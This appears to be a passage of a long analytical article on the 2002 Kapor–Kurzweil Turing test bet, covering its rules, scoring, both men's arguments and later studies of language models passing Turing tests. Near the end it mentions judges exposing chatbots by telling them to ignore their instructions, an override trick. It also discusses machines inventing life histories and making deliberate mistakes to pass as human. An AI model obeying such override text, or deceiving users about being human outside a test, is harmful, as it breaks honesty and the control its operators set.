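# Mitch Kapor and Ray Kurzweil's published arguments for their Turing test bet

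## The bet, its rules and the essays posted with it

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In a Turing test, judges converse by text with people and a machine and try to tell which is the machine. Each man published an essay explaining why he expected to win, and Kurzweil added a reply to Kapor's. The bet is still open. Barnett (2020) posed the question on the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 forecasters put the chance of a pass under the bet's terms at 85 per cent.

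Kapor had founded Lotus Development, which made the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, and by 2002 he was investing in young companies. Kurzweil was an inventor and entrepreneur who had written *The Age of Intelligent Machines* and *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Kurzweil, Ray*, a profile on the business writer Tom Peters's website, later credited him with nine businesses in artificial intelligence.

Their wager was meant to be the first on Long Bets, a public register of long-term bets for charity. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly, both of the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, started the register in 2002. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), a feature in *Wired*, explains that people make grand pronouncements about the future without risking anything and rarely go back to check them, so a public record with money attached might make them think harder. Neither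 bettor can get his money back. The stakes count as charitable donations from the day of the bet, and the foundation invests them until the result is in, keeping half of the growth to cover its costs. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group he co-founded (Daily Dot). If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

### Turing's proposal

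Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question of whether machines can think. He thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them written questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. This gives the version most people now have in mind, in which a questioner has to tell a machine from a person.

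Typed messages keep voice and appearance out of the test. Turing wanted this because he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and because questions and answers can still cover almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the questioner asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, then sets an addition and a chess problem. The respondent declines to write the sonnet and, after a pause of thirty seconds, gets the sum wrong by a hundred. This fits Turing's later point that a machine playing the game well would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

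Turing's paper sets no pass mark, though people often mistake its forecast of computers' progress for one. Turing believed that in about fifty years, so around 2000, computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He never said how long a proper test should last or how skilled the interrogator and the human players should be.

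Turing also varied the format in a 1952 radio broadcast, describing a jury that questions one candidate at a time. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* distinguishes this version from the three-player game of 1950. Researchers still argue over the difference. *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) separates two-player from three-player tests while disputing another researcher's conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails. Anyone who wanted to bet on "the Turing test" therefore had to decide most of the details first.

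### Four texts with one date

The bet came with four texts, all of which carry the date 9 April 2002 on Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net. They make most sense as an exchange, in this order:

1. The rules, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), which Kurzweil prepared in consultation with Kapor.
2. Kurzweil's essay, which argues from the growth of computing power and from progress in reverse-engineering the brain, meaning working out how its regions process information well enough to rebuild their functions in a machine.
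3. Kapor's essay, Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, which takes up Kurzweil's proposal and disputes it.
4. Kurzweil's rejoinder, Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, which goes through Kapor's objections in turn.

Kurzweil evidently knew something of Kapor's view before he wrote his first essay, because he suggests in it that emotion accounts for a good part of Kapor's hesitation. Kapor's essay, by contrast, responds to Kurzweil's finished argument. Kurzweil then answers Kapor in a rejoinder, and the set contains no reply from Kapor.

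Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1*, the bet's page on Long Bets, lists Kapor as the "predictor" and Kurzweil as the "challenger" because the proposition that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029 is Kapor's. The page prints Kapor's essay first and leaves out the rejoinder, so readers see Kapor's doubts about scanning the brain before they see Kurzweil's plan to scan it.

Kapor and Kurzweil both discuss expert systems, programs that reason from rules written down by human specialists. These were the commercial hope of AI in the 1980s. Kapor recalls the investment boom and the bust that followed as a warning about overconfidence. Kurzweil accepts the criticism of expert systems and answers that he has no intention of building one. Neither man discusses large language models, the programs that now take the machine's part in most Turing tests. These models learn from very large amounts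 of text to predict what comes next, and their developers then usually train them further to converse.

### Who takes part, and for how long

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil or someone he names takes one seat, Kapor or someone he names takes another, and those two choose a third member with a middle-ground position. If they cannot agree, Long Now chooses the third member. If Kapor or Kurzweil is unavailable, Long Now may have to fill his seat, and it must then look for the person who best represents the views in his essay.

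The committee picks three judges and three foils, the human participants whom the judges compare with the machine. The judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the three foils and one computer by instant messaging for two hours each, whereas Turing's forecast gave the interrogator five minutes. A trial therefore has 24 hours of interviews (3 judges × 4 candidates × 2 hours), and a session, which has at least three trials, has at least 72 hours.

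All the candidates try to seem human, and all of them may lie. The computer may invent a life history, and in practice it must, because an honest answer about its childhood would reveal that it is a computer.

The rules define both "human" and "computer." Judges, foils and committee members must be biological people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and none may have genetic enhancements beyond the level of people in 2001. The first condition is obviously meant to exclude people with brain implants, but it also covers the use of an external computer. Taken literally, it would exclude nearly everyone who works with a computer, so the committee will have to interpret it sensibly. The computer may use any nonbiological technology, including artificial imitations of neurons, but not living neurons. This is broader than Turing's own rule, which allowed only digital computers. The broader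 rule suits Kurzweil, who expects future machines to use the brain's partly analog methods because those methods are more efficient.

The terms are much looser about the judges' ability. Kapor rests his case on "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine. Kurzweil, in his essay on the *Bet 1* page, also assumes a competent judge and maintains that no bag of simple tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test. Yet *A Wager on the Turing Test* does not require judges to have any expertise or practice in unmasking machines, and leaves the matter to the committee's best judgment. This looks like the largest gap in the terms, since both men's arguments depend on the judges' skill. A judge who spends the two hours on friendly small talk gives the machine a much weaker test than one who has studied how such programs fail.

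Kurzweil, any other committee member or Long Now may call a session before 2029 and supply a computer for it. Kurzweil and the committee members must find the money for any early session they call, and Long Now need not run more than two before the final one. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes under these rules at any time before the end of 2029, and Kapor wins only if none does. Results from other tests do not count, including Bergen's report in *AI systems achieve 50% pass rate in standard three-party Turing test* that three AI systems passed at least half the time.

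Kapor and Kurzweil can agree to change the general rules if the rules turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. If either man is unavailable, the committee can make the changes.

### What counts as a pass

At the end of a trial each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

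- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank, the middle one of the three ranks it receives, equals or beats the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

Suppose the judges rank the computer and the foils H1, H2 and H3 as follows.

| | Computer | H1 | H2 | H3 | Verdict on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | human |
| Judge 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | human |
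| Judge 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | machine |
| Median rank | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |

Two judges call the computer human, so it meets the first condition. Its ranks are 2, 3 and 1, so its median is 2, which equals H3's median but is below H1's 4 and H2's 3. The computer fails the trial because it matched only one foil and needed to match two, even though two of the three judges ranked some person as less human than the machine.

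The result is also fragile, because one judge could have reversed it by swapping the ranks of two middling candidates. If Judge 1 had given the computer 3 and H2 2, instead of the other way round, the computer's median would have risen to 3 and H2's would have dropped to 2. The computer would then have beaten both H2 and H3 and passed.

Under the second condition, the computer always fails with a median rank of 1, usually fails with a median of 2, as in the example, and always passes with a median of 3 or 4. If its median is 1, at least two judges ranked it last, so each foil came last with at most one judge and has a median of at least 2. If its median is 3, a foil needs a median of 4 to beat it, which takes at least two top ranks. The three judges give only three top ranks in total, so at most one foil can do this.

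The ranking condition is usually the harder one to meet. If each judge calls exactly one candidate a machine, the one they rank last, then any computer that meets the ranking condition also meets the first condition, because at most one judge has ranked it last and at least two have called it human. But a computer can meet the first condition and still fail the ranking. If these judges ranked the candidates at random, each would call the computer human three times in four, and at least two of the three would do so 84 per cent of the time. The computer would meet the ranking condition in only 9 trials out of 16, or about 56 per cent. Without the ranking, having three human foils would have made the test easier for the computer, because a judge who couldn't tell the candidates apart could wrongly call any of three people a machine.

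That 56 per cent is also the chance that a machine indistinguishable from the foils would pass a single trial with these judges. The published rules leave out how the results of several trials combine, and this could decide who wins. If a machine needs to pass only one of three independent trials, an indistinguishable one would pass the session about 92 per cent of the time. If it needs two, the figure is 59 per cent, and if it needs all three, 18 per cent. The committee has the power to fill in missing details such as this.

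## Kurzweil's case: faster computers and a reverse-engineered brain

Kurzweil thinks simple tricks won't fool a competent judge, so a machine would need the full range of human intelligence to pass the test. He argues that before the end of 2029 engineers will have brain-like computing power and software, and that the machine will finish its education by reading.

Kurzweil could win the bet even if he is wrong in his opening claim that passing the test requires human intelligence. If a simpler method gets a machine past the judges, he wins sooner than he expected. But the claim explains why he chose to copy the brain's methods, which is an obvious plan if the test requires human intelligence and the brain is the only working example of it.

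### The law of accelerating returns

Fifteen months before the bet, Kurzweil (2001) set out the theory behind his forecast in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He claims that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement also rises. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so better computers speed up the work. People also spend more on developing computing as it gets cheaper. Any one technology eventually nears its physical limits and levels off, but Kurzweil thinks another then takes over and continues the overall trend.

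His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The chart covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The speed a dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000. Kurzweil expected engineers to run out of ways to shrink flat silicon chips by 2019 and then move to three-dimensional circuits.

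He also gives a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to V, so

dW/dt = kW

and both quantities grow exponentially. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially as well, which gives

dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W

and a growth rate that itself rises exponentially. (The solution he printed is slightly off. It has t² in the exponent where the correct one has e^(at), so the model gives faster growth than he wrote down.)

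The result depends heavily on the assumption that twice the computing power produces knowledge twice as fast. If new knowledge instead arrives in proportion to the square root of computing power, V, then with constant spending, total knowledge, W, grows only as t² rather than exponentially. Kurzweil calls his model conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. But he has no separate measure of knowledge, so his argument depends on the historical chart.

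*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that in his 2005 book Kurzweil cherry-picked technologies that fit the law and ignored many that violated it. His argument for the bet requires the law to hold only for computing and brain research.

### 140 years of progress in 30

Kurzweil quantifies the law in his reply to Kapor. He writes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the next thirty years will bring as much progress as 140 years would at today's rate. By the same measure, he says, the past 140 years brought only about 30 years of progress.

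The figure of 140 years counts each whole decade at a rate that progress reaches only at the decade's end. The first decade ends at twice today's rate, so it counts as 20 years. The second counts as 40 and the third as 80. If the rate instead doubles smoothly each decade, the total is 10/ln 2 × (2³ − 1), or about 101 years.

| Method | Next 30 years | Past 140 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its closing rate | 140 | 20 |
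| Smooth doubling | 101 | 14 |
| Kurzweil's figures | 140 | 30 |

He counted the same way in 2001, when he forecast a century of progress in 25 years (20 + 40 + half of 80) and about 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century. The figure for the past is harder to explain, because neither method gives as much as 30, which would require the rate to have doubled about every 21 years. Kurzweil could defend that, since he thinks the doubling time used to be longer, but he would then be using different doubling times for the past and the future.

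These slips don't weaken his argument much, since 101 years of progress in 30 years would still be remarkable. A bigger problem is that he never defines a year of progress, so nobody can check whether the rate doubles every decade.

### The brain's capacity

Kurzweil estimates how much computing a brain does by multiplying three round numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 operations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

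In his bet essay, Kurzweil argues that silicon chips could match the human brain's computing capacity before 2020. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he expects $1,000 of computing to match it in about twenty years, and adds that people dispute claims about the software more than claims about the hardware.

He admits that other estimates are higher or lower, but thinks that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by only a few years. This is a little optimistic, because if computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error would move the date by ten years, more than a third of the term of the bet.

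### Software from brain scans

Kurzweil agrees that a fast computer is useless here without the right software, which he calls the harder part. He proposes copying the brain's methods region by region. In the bet essay, he says researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's hundreds of regions. His favourite example is Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which runs in real time and can locate and identify sounds. Researchers in San Diego had also wired electronic neurons into a network of spiny lobster neurons, and the mixed network behaved much like an all-biological one.

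To model the rest, researchers would need far better scans. They could slice a frozen brain and image it layer by layer. Kurzweil thought it would be more practical to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries to record every connection from close up. In the bet essay, he expects such scanners in 20 to 25 years, between 2022 and 2027. In the 2001 essay, he expects them around 2030, too late for the bet. Kapor complains that Kurzweil wants to "have it both ways" on whether the plan needs this undeveloped technology. The dates support the complaint, because if the scanners arrived around 2030, Kurzweil would have to rely on other kinds of scan.

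Kurzweil argues that scanning and modelling also improve exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument as he developed it in 2005. It points out that although Kurzweil says understanding of the brain is growing fast, he never measures that growth in years or compares it with the growth of hardware, so it is unclear why the software should be ready in time.

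Kurzweil thinks reverse-engineering the brain is manageable because the genome, which contains all the instructions for growing one, is small. He estimates that it holds about 23 million bytes of useful information once the repetition is removed. (In 2001 his estimate was 100 million, about the size of Microsoft Word.) An adult brain holds far more information than the genome, and Kurzweil says the brain's complexity grows more than ten-million-fold as a person interacts with the world.

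So the genome limits only the size of the brain's initial design, and a short design can still be very hard to understand. The genome is a recipe that works inside a living cell, and knowing its length doesn't explain how the finished brain processes a sentence. The argument better supports the idea that a fairly small program could learn what a person learns, if someone found the right program.

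The learned part would come from education. Once a machine has basic language, Kurzweil expects it to read the world's books, journals and websites and learn from them on its own. In 2001 he expected that machines would read with understanding during the 2010s. Kapor's main reply is that people never write down most of what they know, which is part of his case about body and emotion.

### Is the brain a computer?

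Kapor also disputes Kurzweil's basic premise that reproducing the brain's information processing would reproduce what matters about human thought. He calls this "an assumption, not a result."

He was right about that in 2002. A model of hearing and a few lobster neurons show that engineers can imitate parts of a nervous system, and Kurzweil extrapolated from these parts to the whole. But the bet only requires a machine to write text that judges accept as human, and a machine might do that without a human mental life, even if Kapor is right about the brain. Kapor's objection therefore weakens Kurzweil's account of how a machine would pass the test more than it weakens his prediction that one will.

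Kapor argues that comparing the brain to a computer leaves out things such as hormones, which regulate emotion and, through it, thinking. In his view, scientists knew almost nothing about how closely the brain and the hormone system interact. Kurzweil agrees that thought involves more than the brain, but replies that the hormone system is orders of magnitude simpler than the brain and carries very little information, so it adds little to the work of reverse-engineering the brain.

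A slow signal such as a hormone can still matter a great deal if it changes how millions of neurons respond to everything else. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists hormones among the factors that a faithful copy of a brain might need. According to the report, most models also still leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Researchers have working sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of neuromodulators and related signalling molecules. They don't yet know which biological details matter, so Kurzweil was too quick to dismiss hormones.

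Kapor's last argument against the brain-as-computer idea is that scientists have always described the body in terms of the technology of their day, with the heart as a pump and the brain as a telephone switchboard. He predicts that they will drop the computer metaphor too. The heart is an odd example, because it really is a pump. Some metaphors turn into good theories, and the history can't show whether the computer metaphor is one of them.

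Kurzweil replies that Kapor has the wrong kind of computer in mind, because future machines will use massively parallel, self-organizing and partly analog methods like the brain's. This answers the objection that brains don't work like desktop computers, but it doesn't address the deeper doubt about whether computation of any kind is enough.

The mathematician Roger Penrose had offered a specific reason for that doubt, proposing that the brain depends on quantum effects that ordinary computers can't reproduce. Kurzweil replies in the bet essay that even if so, engineers could build machines that use quantum effects too. That is a fair answer to the claim that machines can never think, but it helps him less in a bet with a deadline, because if Penrose were right, 2 × 10¹⁶ would be the wrong target and nobody would know the right one.

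### How the hardware forecast turned out

In 2001 Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second by 2010. They took two or three years longer, depending on the measure, but still reached that speed in time for the bet. HPCwire's *TOP500 Gets Dressed Up with New Blue Genes* (2012) reports that IBM's Sequoia had a theoretical peak of 20.1 petaflops in June 2012, just over Kurzweil's figure (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second). On the standard Linpack benchmark, though, Sequoia sustained only 16.3 petaflops. Titan, which replaced Sequoia at the top of the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, reached 17.59 (TOP500, 2012). China's Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's figure the next year with 33.86 petaflops (TOP500, 2013).

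The claim that improvement keeps speeding up has proved less accurate. Computing kept improving exponentially, but the doubling time did not shorten. TOP500 (2014) noted a slowdown, with the combined power of the 500 machines growing only 23 per cent in a year. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. Over about eighteen years that is a doubling every sixteen months, which is also the pace he gives elsewhere in the book. In 2001 he had put the doubling time at twelve months and falling. The formula he fitted to the 20th-century data implies that computing per dollar would grow about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, some twenty times more than he reports.

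It is much less certain that 2 × 10¹⁶ was the right target. Kurzweil halved it to 10¹⁶ in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, and by 2024 he was using 10¹⁴. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 to 4 million operations a second for each neuron in a simulated mouse brain, or about 10¹⁴ for the whole mouse brain. At the same rate per neuron, the 100 billion neurons Kurzweil assumes for a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 4 × 10¹⁷. His latest figure for a person is therefore about what they allow for a mouse, and the top of the human range is 4,000 times higher.

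Much of the gap depends on what people count. Simulating every neuron takes far more computation than reproducing what a brain region does, perhaps 1,000 times more by an estimate that Kurzweil cited in 2001. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures how fast a system moves information rather than how fast it does arithmetic, and puts the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, a 35-fold range. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise think that memory and the links between chips, which Kurzweil's calculation leaves out, now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw speed does.

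### How far brain mapping has come

Brain research has fallen much further behind his schedule. In 2001 Kurzweil expected complete maps of every relevant neuron and connection in the human brain to be possible in the 2020s. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals. The largest is that of the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons.

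Researchers had mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections but is 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain. They had also imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of the human brain, and had fully checked 104 of its about 16,000 neurons.

Mapping did speed up, though far more slowly than computing. Researchers took nearly forty years to get from a worm's 300 neurons to the fruit fly, so the number of neurons mapped doubled about every four years. At that pace, a human connectome would take another 80 years or more. But this estimate rests on only two data points, and AI tools now do much of the tracing that people once did by hand, so the wait could be far shorter. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for a zebrafish larva, but at that price, mapping 100 billion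 human neurons would still cost $10 trillion.

Recording a living brain at work is harder still. The amount of neural activity researchers can record at once has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil's 2005 book described the resolution of scanning tools as doubling every year. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling the individual cells apart.

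No one has built the capillary robots Kurzweil predicted, either. Researchers record living brains with electrodes, ultrasound, microscopes and external scanners. To map individual connections, they still have to remove the brain after death and slice it.

Faster computers can't make up for this. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations, run on large computer clusters, that approach the human brain in size but use simplified neurons and lack the data needed to set them up properly. Brain science has fallen further behind computing than Kurzweil expected.

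### Machines that learned language by reading

Kurzweil planned to work out how the brain handles language, build a machine on those principles and then let it read. Engineers got machines to converse without waiting for maps of the brain. A large language model is a general-purpose network that picks up grammar, facts and conversational habits together as it learns to predict text, so nobody has to give it basic language first.

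Kurzweil's 2001 essay lists several ways to get the software. One is to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language and learn from documents. But he called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario" and built his case for the bet around it.

Kurzweil can still claim a good deal of credit. He answered Kapor's criticism of expert systems by saying that the future lay with pattern recognition and self-organizing networks, and language models are closer to those than to hand-written rules. Hardware also mattered as much as he thought it would. He explains in his 2024 book that many-layered networks, an old idea, became practical only in the 2010s, when computing power and training data were cheap enough. By his figures, a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computing power in 2016 as in 1969.

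The same book undercuts the brain-scanning part of his case. Kurzweil writes that neural networks let people solve problems "without understanding them," and that researchers devised the method before they knew in detail how biological networks are organized. They took from the brain a rough idea of simple units with adjustable connections, and didn't need models of two dozen of its regions, let alone all of them.

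Zanichelli and colleagues' distinction between emulation and simulation helps explain why this was enough. An emulation reproduces the processes inside a brain, while a simulation only has to match the brain's output. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make one up. That is a failure for a scientist trying to copy a brain, but in the bet the machine has to invent a childhood anyway, and the judges see only the text.

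## Kapor's case: body, emotion and knowledge never written down

Kapor thinks text alone is enough to expose a machine. He argues that a computer has no body or feelings, so it can't talk convincingly about being human. He also argues that a machine can't learn what it would need to know from books, because people never write most of it down.

### A judge who asks about being human

A judge can ask about any subject, including art, science, friendship and the candidate's past, and can ask for an unusual analogy between them. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT (the American college admissions test) or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as IBM's Watson did in 2011. He thought both depended on storing and recalling facts. He found it much harder to imagine a machine matching people's ability to combine ideas in new ways, and he suspected that computer scientists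 who expected such a machine were underrating people.

His argument from experience has four steps:

1. Human thought depends on having a body, living in an environment, feeling emotions and being aware of oneself. Feelings even limit what a person is able to think.
2. A computer has no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness, so it can't have human experiences.
3. Without those experiences, it can't talk convincingly about the most human subjects.
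4. A smart judge will ask about those subjects and catch it.

Here Kapor conflates the claim that a machine without human experience lacks something with the claim that this lack will show in what it types. Only the second claim matters for the bet. *Language writ large* describes language models as lacking sensorimotor grounding (the ability to connect words to the things they refer to through the senses and action) but often producing text that nobody can tell from a person's.

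Kapor expects a machine's lack of human experience to show mainly because people know how things look, sound, smell and feel, and talk about this to each other in many ways. But this helps Kurzweil, because a machine can learn from what people constantly say and write about their experiences. And if a human foil can't put some part of her experience into words, it won't appear in her answers, so the judge can't use it to tell her from the machine.

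A better version of the argument is that a foil can use her body during the interview to answer a question nobody has written about. A judge could ask every candidate to press their tongue against their lower teeth, say "good morning," and describe which sounds change. The foil can try it, while the machine has to work out the answer from what it has read about tongues and speech. In two hours, a judge could ask dozens of questions like this.

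### Tacit knowledge

Kapor says that anyone who expects a machine to pass must explain where it will get its knowledge. Kurzweil's answer was that the machine would read. Kapor replies that people learn mainly from experience, with book learning as a layer on top. He argues that most of what they know about physical, perceptual and emotional life is tacit, meaning that they use it but don't, or can't, put it into words, so a machine won't get it by reading.

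Such a machine might become a kind of savant, with an enormous memory and glaring gaps. Kapor thinks a judge would spot it as easily as she would tell a human savant from other people. The comparison doesn't quite work, because a judge who noticed a human savant's odd gaps would have no reason to call him a machine. She might well rank him below the other candidates, though, and under the bet's rules a machine can also fail because of a low rank.

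Kapor argues that people know things they can't explain. This is similar to Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, though Kapor doesn't mention him. Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. Most cyclists do this without being able to explain it.

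Kapor concludes too quickly that a machine can't learn from text what people never state. Native English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and not "an old little lovely house." Few of them could give the rule, but they follow it when they write, so a language model can learn it from their sentences. Tacit knowledge is unavailable from text only if it doesn't affect what people write. That is probably true of knowing how to balance on a bicycle, but the judges can't test for that because they can only ask the candidates to talk about cycling.

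### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil agrees that people are embodied, but replies that machines will have bodies too, in both real and virtual reality. This is his weakest reply, because a robot body is very different from a human one, and a machine recently given a body has no childhood to remember. The reply also unnecessarily accepts Kapor's assumption that a machine must have a body to pass the test.

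Kurzweil also agrees that emotion is at least as basic as cognition. In both of his essays he calls perceiving and responding to emotion the most complex thing people do. But he thinks that because a biological system does this, scientists can work out how, and he makes it the main target of his plan to reverse-engineer the brain. Brain research is so far behind his schedule that a machine that handles emotion by 2029 will probably have learned to do so from text.

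Kurzweil's reply on consciousness is much stronger. He separates what a conscious person can do, such as reflect on herself and her relations with others, from consciousness as an "ultimate ontological reality." The Turing test measures only performance, so a machine needs a good model of itself and of other people, whether or not it feels anything. Kapor could still argue that nothing can perform this well without real experience, but that is a testable prediction about what machines will be able to do.

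Kurzweil calls the point about book learning Kapor's "most compelling" argument. He agrees that most experience is not book learning, but answers that machines will also learn by dealing with people and by watching people interact over the web. This changes his original plan quite a lot, because reading would no longer be enough to educate the machine.

Kurzweil also concedes that a machine will have to surpass human intelligence to pass as a human, because even people find an invented past harder to defend than a real one. The human foils can tell the truth. The machine's disadvantage should matter more in a longer interview, because a judge with two hours can come back to a sister or a first job mentioned an hour earlier. Language models do have one advantage here, since each reply can draw on the full text of the conversation so far, if it fits within the model's limits.

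### What models learn from text about bodies and feelings

Psychologists have tested whether text carries the knowledge Kapor thought it left out. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by language models. Some ratings concerned the senses and the body, such as how strongly a word is connected with smell or the hands. Others concerned qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is.

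The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) explain in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that the models' ratings matched people's best on qualities that don't directly involve the senses or movement, less well on the senses, and least well on movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, matched people's ratings more closely than the text-only models did on how concrete a word is and how easily it brings a picture to mind.

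This is good evidence for Kapor's claim that a machine without a body lacks something. It also gives some support to his claim that the lack will show, because the models gave their ratings in text. But the researchers found the difference by comparing thousands of ratings with averages from many people. A judge in the bet has three foils, who will disagree about how strongly "cheese" is connected with the hands. She would struggle to see the same pattern in two hours of conversation.

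A machine may also be able to close the gap without a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on a sample of human ratings substantially improved models' performance. Kurzweil's side could do the same, and also train its machine on pictures and sound. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 short tests of 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges. The tasks included conversation and word association, as well as estimating colours and predicting where people will look.

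Kapor's case looks weaker on emotion than on the body. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 per cent, against 56 per cent for the people in the original validation studies.

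ChatGPT-4 could write such tests too. Schlegel and colleagues gave its versions and the originals to 467 people, who found them about equally difficult.

So a good deal of knowledge about emotion is available in text. But these tests suit a reader of books, because they are multiple choice and their designers took many of the correct answers from psychological theories or from experts. Kapor was thinking of a judge who follows up an answer by asking how it felt. Someone who always knows the best way to comfort a crying colleague may also not seem very human, so a machine in the bet might do better to get some of these questions wrong, just as Turing's machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

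### Turing tests of language models

The most direct evidence comes from Turing tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then decide which was the person. Two groups, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games in all. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a fifteen-minute test with 205 more people.

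Some of the models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others had some background information but no persona. ELIZA is a simple program from the 1960s that follows written rules. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
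| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

When given a persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out on their own how to do so. This limitation doesn't support Kapor's case much, because engineers can write the instructions before the test.

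Kapor's advice to the judge worked poorly in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Judges asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half of the games, but questions about human experience were among the least effective, along with questions about the weather. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they typed something strange or tried a known trick for getting a chatbot to break its instructions, such as telling it to ignore them.

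The judges chose their own questions, so perhaps the better judges preferred the tricks. The median game also had only eight messages, far short of the sustained probing Kapor had in mind. Still, the result fits Xu and colleagues' findings. People write about love and wind constantly, so a judge who wants to use the machine's lack of a body should probably ask about physical details that nobody bothers to describe.

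Kapor also wrote that the computer's problem would be what it "does not know and cannot know." In these games, gaps in people's knowledge were often a better clue. Judges were especially likely to be right when they picked someone as the human for not knowing something any AI would know.

### Stricter tests and the terms of the bet

Other researchers have got very different results. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, compared an easy test with a harder one. In the easy test, people chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always a machine. When the machine played a persona, 44 per cent of them recognized that it was a machine. In the harder test, judges had five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, and the judge and the person each earned a bonus if the judge was right. The judges were right 71 per cent of the time.

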